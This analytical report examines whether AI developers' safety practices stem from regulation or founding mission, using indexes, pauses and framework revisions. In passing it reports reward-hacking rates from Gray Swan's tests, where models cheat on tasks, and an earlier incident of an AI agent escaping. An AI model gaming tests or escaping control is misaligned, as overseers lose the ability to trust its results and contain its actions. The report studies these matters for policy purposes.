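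OpenAI's August pause most likely came from its own judgement, under heavy publicity and a threat of litigation. The case that Anthropic acted on its own judgement is a little stronger, because most of the criticism that summer fell on OpenAI. But Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI did, when journalists and regulators would have been looking for similar cases elsewhere. Legal pressure had grown by the time of OpenAI's September pause, because the Commission had begun asking about security, but that pause also followed further trouble with OpenAI's agents. Outside observers cannot attribute any of these pauses to a single cause.

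There is clearer evidence that direct government pressure affects release dates than that it affects training. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request before launching it in July, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under the June export-control order. In both cases officials dealt with one company about one model, and neither case depended on a published framework.

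Governments can also push companies to relax their published limits. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic thus kept to a written limit despite a financial incentive to break it. However, when journalists pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible part in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's "red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

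The institute also found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses. The companies changed their documents to fit the business they wanted, much as some of them did with their pledges to pause.

### Whether disclosure works slowly

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that eleven months is too short a test, because a framework or safety report matters most years later, when a court or regulator can compare it with what the company did.

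A company's published statements give a plaintiff something to state as fact from the first day of a suit, before any judge has ordered the company to hand over its internal records. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges the company's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true but cannot yet prove. The Midas Project's complaint also depended on OpenAI having published a framework.

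The reply is weaker for incidents. The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI about Hugging Face cited Reuters and Tom's Hardware because no public filing existed. California's yearly digest of incident reports need not mention the best-known incident of 2026, because it fell below the reporting threshold. The underlying reports can give officials a record, but families, journalists and rival companies cannot see them.

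Records also help only if they are accurate. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and researchers including Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The AI Office already has the power to evaluate models itself, but it had not announced any evaluations by early December.

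The November questions may be more useful than the August ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic have to describe how they changed their practices. If another agent escapes and someone reports it to the AI Office, the Office can compare what happened with what the company said it had fixed.

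## Separating regulatory exposure from founding mission

Anthropic has the highest score in the AI Safety Index. It is American, and its founders say they started it for the sake of safety, so either fact could explain the score. A developer with the same founding purpose in another country would help separate the two explanations, but every frontier developer whose founders declared a safety purpose is American. The table sorts the nine developers in the index by home country and founding purpose.

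| Home | Safety as a founding purpose | Other founding purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, and arguably OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Elsewhere | None | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |

A few of these entries are debatable. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit to make advanced AI benefit humanity, a broader goal than safety. DeepMind's founders, who started it in London, worried early about advanced AI but described the company's purpose as solving intelligence. Google has owned it since 2014.

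A founding purpose can also lose force over time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) credits Anthropic with the most coherent founding proposition on safety in its field, but adds that the investment it needed to stay at the frontier brought expectations of returns, which will increasingly compete with the mission.

### Confounders and mediators

Home country may be a confounder, a factor linked to both a developer's founding mission and its safety practice that can make the mission seem to produce the practice. Many of the people who worry about catastrophic AI risk live in California, as do many investors who might fund them, so a safety-branded company is more likely to start there. California's authorities, courts and journalists also affect how every company there behaves, whatever its founders believe. Anthropic could therefore look careful partly because of its location, even if its mission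 had no effect. Comparing it only with other American developers removes most of this problem.

A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. For example, a safety mission might lead a company to sell mainly to businesses, which then ask for audits that improve its safety practice. The audits would be one of the ways the mission affects practice. The table gives invented numbers for three American companies.

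| Invented company | Points from leaders' own choices | Points from buyers' audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mission, business customers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No safety mission, business customers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No safety mission, consumer customers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company with the mission chose business customers because of its mission, the mission's effect is the full 1.0, and comparing the company only with the other business supplier captures just 0.6 of it. If it would have sold to businesses anyway, the effect is 0.6, and comparing it with the consumer company exaggerates the effect. The right comparison therefore depends on why the company sells to businesses, which outsiders rarely know.

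A developer's mission can also affect safety practice through the law. If Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53 pass, the law is partly a result of its mission, and so is some of what Anthropic and its rivals now do to comply. The mission also deserves some credit for the practices of rivals that copied Anthropic's first safety policy. Any improvement among rivals narrows Anthropic's lead, so judging the mission by that lead can underestimate its effect.

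Holding a mediator fixed can make an effect look larger. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated data on education and breast cancer. Women with more education had a risk about 2 percentage points higher, and the difference rose to 13 points when the researchers held smoking fixed. Education also made women less likely to smoke, which lowered their risk, and holding smoking fixed removed that benefit.

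Something similar could happen with disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally break a transparency law if complying would expose them to copyright or privacy claims. Penalties tied to California's law on training data, AB 2013, are at most $2,500 per violation, far less than a copyright suit could cost. Suppose a safety mission led a company to publish more, the publications attracted lawsuits, and the company's lawyers then made it publish less. Comparing only companies with the same number of lawsuits would hide that later drop and make the mission look better for disclosure than it is.

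The same factor can be a confounder for one question and a mediator for another. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of diarrhoea among children in Kenya, explains that if one cause also influences a second, researchers need a separate analysis for each. To estimate the effect of mission, researchers should hold home country fixed. To estimate the full effect of home country, they should not hold mission fixed, because the United States may affect safety practice partly by producing safety-branded companies. A single calculation that includes country, mission and customers therefore cannot estimate both effects.

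### Anthropic's lead in the July 2026 index

This worked example uses scores from the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which the institute still listed as current on 2 December 2026. Anthropic scored 2.66.

| Compared with | Their average score | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|
| The other eight developers | 1.101 | 1.559 |
| The other four American developers | 1.565 | 1.095 |

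Holding home country fixed reduces Anthropic's lead from 1.56 points to 1.10, a fall of about 30 percent (0.464 / 1.559). The fall is about 20 percent if Google DeepMind is classified as British. If OpenAI is classified as safety-branded alongside Anthropic, the two companies' average lead over the rest falls by about 26 percent.

The remaining 70 percent can't be attributed to mission alone, because the five American developers share most of their legal duties but also differ in customers, size and age. Google and Meta are much older and larger than Anthropic and run consumer services with billions of users, while xAI is two years younger than Anthropic. Any of these differences could raise or lower a score. A developer's mission could also influence which customers it has, so adjusting for customers might remove some of the mission's effect.

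The institute's survey raises the same difficulty, because xAI is the only American developer that did not answer it. Without xAI, Anthropic's lead over the other American developers falls from 1.10 to 0.79. Leaving xAI out is fair if answering the survey only gave reviewers more to credit. But if a safety mission makes a company more willing to answer, leaving xAI out hides part of the mission's effect.

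The grades may also be a poor measure of a founding mission's effect. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documented practices, and a founding mission would probably have much of its effect through that culture. But the reviewers knew which company they were grading, so Anthropic's reputation for safety may have raised its scores.

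### Companies under the same rules

Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest match in regulatory exposure. Both are based in San Francisco, sell to consumers and businesses, and have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so any differences in their safety practices are unlikely to be due to the law.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 0.38 points in the Safety Index. In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI. The only things OpenAI disclosed that Anthropic did not were a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in the AI and a policy on keeping and deleting users' data.

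The models' behaviour does not follow the same order. In Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, reported by iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of cases, although xAI has the same state and European legal duties. The difference must therefore come from something other than written law.

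This comparison is limited because OpenAI also began with a public-spirited purpose, so its mission differs from Anthropic's only in degree. Meta and xAI contrast more sharply with Anthropic in mission, but their customers and products also differ more from Anthropic's.

### The same company before and after a law

A company's founding purpose is the same before and after a law takes effect, so comparing the company with itself across that period removes many differences between firms. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn of it from the developer's own explanation of the revision.

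Developers explained eight of these twelve revisions. In those eight, the explanations missed 30 percent of the important changes altogether. The share rises to 64 percent if it includes changes for which the explanation mentioned only the general kind of commitment. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the important changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

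Explanations did not improve after 1 January 2026, although SB 53 requires large developers to justify important changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three explained revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a traced revision from both periods.

| Developer | Revision | Silent changes (strict) | Share of changed commitments weakened, removed or moved |
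|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 56% | 82% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 67% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 75% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 48% | 38% |

The two companies moved in opposite directions under the same law, and Anthropic, the one with the safety brand, moved in the wrong direction. In explaining its February revision, Anthropic did not mention some of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, marked-up copies showing every change in the text. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February one, which was its largest.

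xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, according to Zhu, including the latest in June 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The law's duty covers any "material modification", a term it does not define.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Eight revisions are too few to isolate the effect of a law, and companies prepare for a law before it takes effect. Anthropic's February revision changed its voluntary policy, not the separate compliance framework it wrote for SB 53. That framework has an itemised list of changes for its four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

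### Companies just above and below SB 53's thresholds

SB 53's main duties apply to a developer with $510 million in revenue but not to one with $490 million, though the two have much in common. If many developers clustered around the revenue threshold, a jump in safety practice there would be good evidence that the law caused it. Legislators raised the threshold before passing the bill, so an earlier version may have covered some companies that the final law does not.

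Hardly any companies are in that group now, because they would also need to have trained a model above the computing threshold. The legal publisher JD Supra reports that few companies have publicly said they have, and cites a projection of around 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers that belong to large companies cannot be in the group, because the law counts their affiliates' revenue.

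Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is a possible test case. It is another safety-branded American company, and it said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. With nothing to sell, it would be far below SB 53's revenue threshold, so if it published a detailed framework anyway, its mission would be a more likely reason than the law. But outsiders do not know how much computing power it has used, and a company without customers also lacks other pressures that companies near the threshold face.

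Companies can also choose which side of the law's thresholds to be on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that some will stay just below the computing threshold or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. Those companies would probably be the ones that most dislike safety duties. The group just below the thresholds would then be less careful than average for reasons unrelated to the law, so comparing it with the group just above would exaggerate the law's effect.

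The revenue threshold may change. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to The National Law Review. If legislators lowered the threshold, researchers could study the newly covered companies before and after the change.

### One company in strict and lax markets

Founders have the same beliefs in every country where their company sells, so if a developer has stronger safeguards in one market than in another, the difference probably comes from local rules, customers or scrutiny.

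Alibaba is a good test case because it must file its public chatbot with Chinese regulators but also releases model weights that people abroad can run without its controls. A tester could send the same harmful requests to the Chinese service and to a copy of the model running elsewhere. A large difference in the responses would suggest that Alibaba adds protections to the service its regulator oversees. Some of that difference might exist because one is a finished product and the other a bare model, so a hosted Alibaba service abroad would be a better comparison than downloaded weights.

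This design cannot confirm that a mission matters. When Anthropic put a hidden mark on all of Claude's output worldwide, it may have acted on principle, or it may have wanted to avoid maintaining two versions. Either motive would lead to the same behaviour in every market. The design also misses work that a developer does once for each model, such as testing for dangerous abilities. Comparing American states would not help much either, since companies are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states, according to Brookings.

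### Measures that no law required

A developer that does more than any law requires might be acting on its mission. Developers can go well beyond SB 53 because it lacks SB 1047's stricter duties and, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out, does not directly require third-party evaluation.

The table lists practices that developers adopted when no binding rule required them, along with the best explanation for each that does not depend on the developer's founding mission.

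| When | Practice | Developer | How exposure could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First published safety frameworks | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Legislators were discussing AI laws |
| 2024 | British government testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as part of the release process | Anthropic | Good relations with governments |
| May 2025 | Stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, before tests were conclusive | Anthropic | European duties were three months away |
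| From 2025 | Redlines of its safety policy | Anthropic | Cheap, and visible to critics |
| By mid-2026 | Regular reports on malicious uses it had disrupted | OpenAI | Good publicity |
| By mid-2026 | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws linked to catastrophic risk | Meta | Cheap security testing |
| February 2026 | Public reports on overall risk every three to six months | Anthropic | Authorities already receive similar information |
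| April 2026 | Restricted access to Mythos | Anthropic | Fear of lawsuits and government action after an attack |
| August and September 2026 | Pauses in some training | OpenAI and Anthropic | Publicity and legal threats after the break-ins |
| September 2026 | A pledge to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" | Anthropic and OpenAI | Public alarm, and a chance to shape later laws |

Anthropic appears most often in the table, as one would expect if its mission mattered. But it also publicises its voluntary work more thoroughly than most developers, and has a web page listing its practices under the commitments they serve. A company that did as much without publicising it would not appear. OpenAI and Meta appear too, so going beyond the law does not require a founding purpose like Anthropic's.

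Regulatory exposure explains the easy, visible measures well, including the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results. The signatories included Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as Anthropic. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the promises do not appear to go much further than existing ones, and the accord's text says it may make sense to turn them into law over time.

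Regulatory exposure less easily explains Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, because restricting a product reduces sales. Anthropic says it gave access to its launch partners and then to over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software, instead of selling it to everyone. A company with no safety mission might still have done this to avoid blame for a major cyberattack. The government's order against Fable 5 two months later suggests that this worry would have been reasonable.

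Anthropic's governance is also hard to explain by regulation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect directors and will over time appoint a majority of the board. No AI law requires the trust, and it limits the power of investors, whose money the company needs. A business customer might find it reassuring, but few would require it in a contract. The trust's powers matter less if it never uses them against the company's commercial interests, and outsiders have little evidence of whether it would.

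Some safety measures increase a company's legal exposure. The Center for AI Safety reports a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss pacing development together. A company that only wanted to avoid legal trouble would have stayed out of that discussion. But the defendants include companies that did not brand themselves around safety when they were founded, and slower development could save all of them money.

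Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is the hardest case to explain by regulatory exposure, because the strongest legal and financial pressure was for fewer limits. Employees and some customers may have approved of the refusal, so the decision was not free of outside influence. It is also only one case, and Anthropic had a military contract to lose only because it had already relaxed an earlier ban on military uses.
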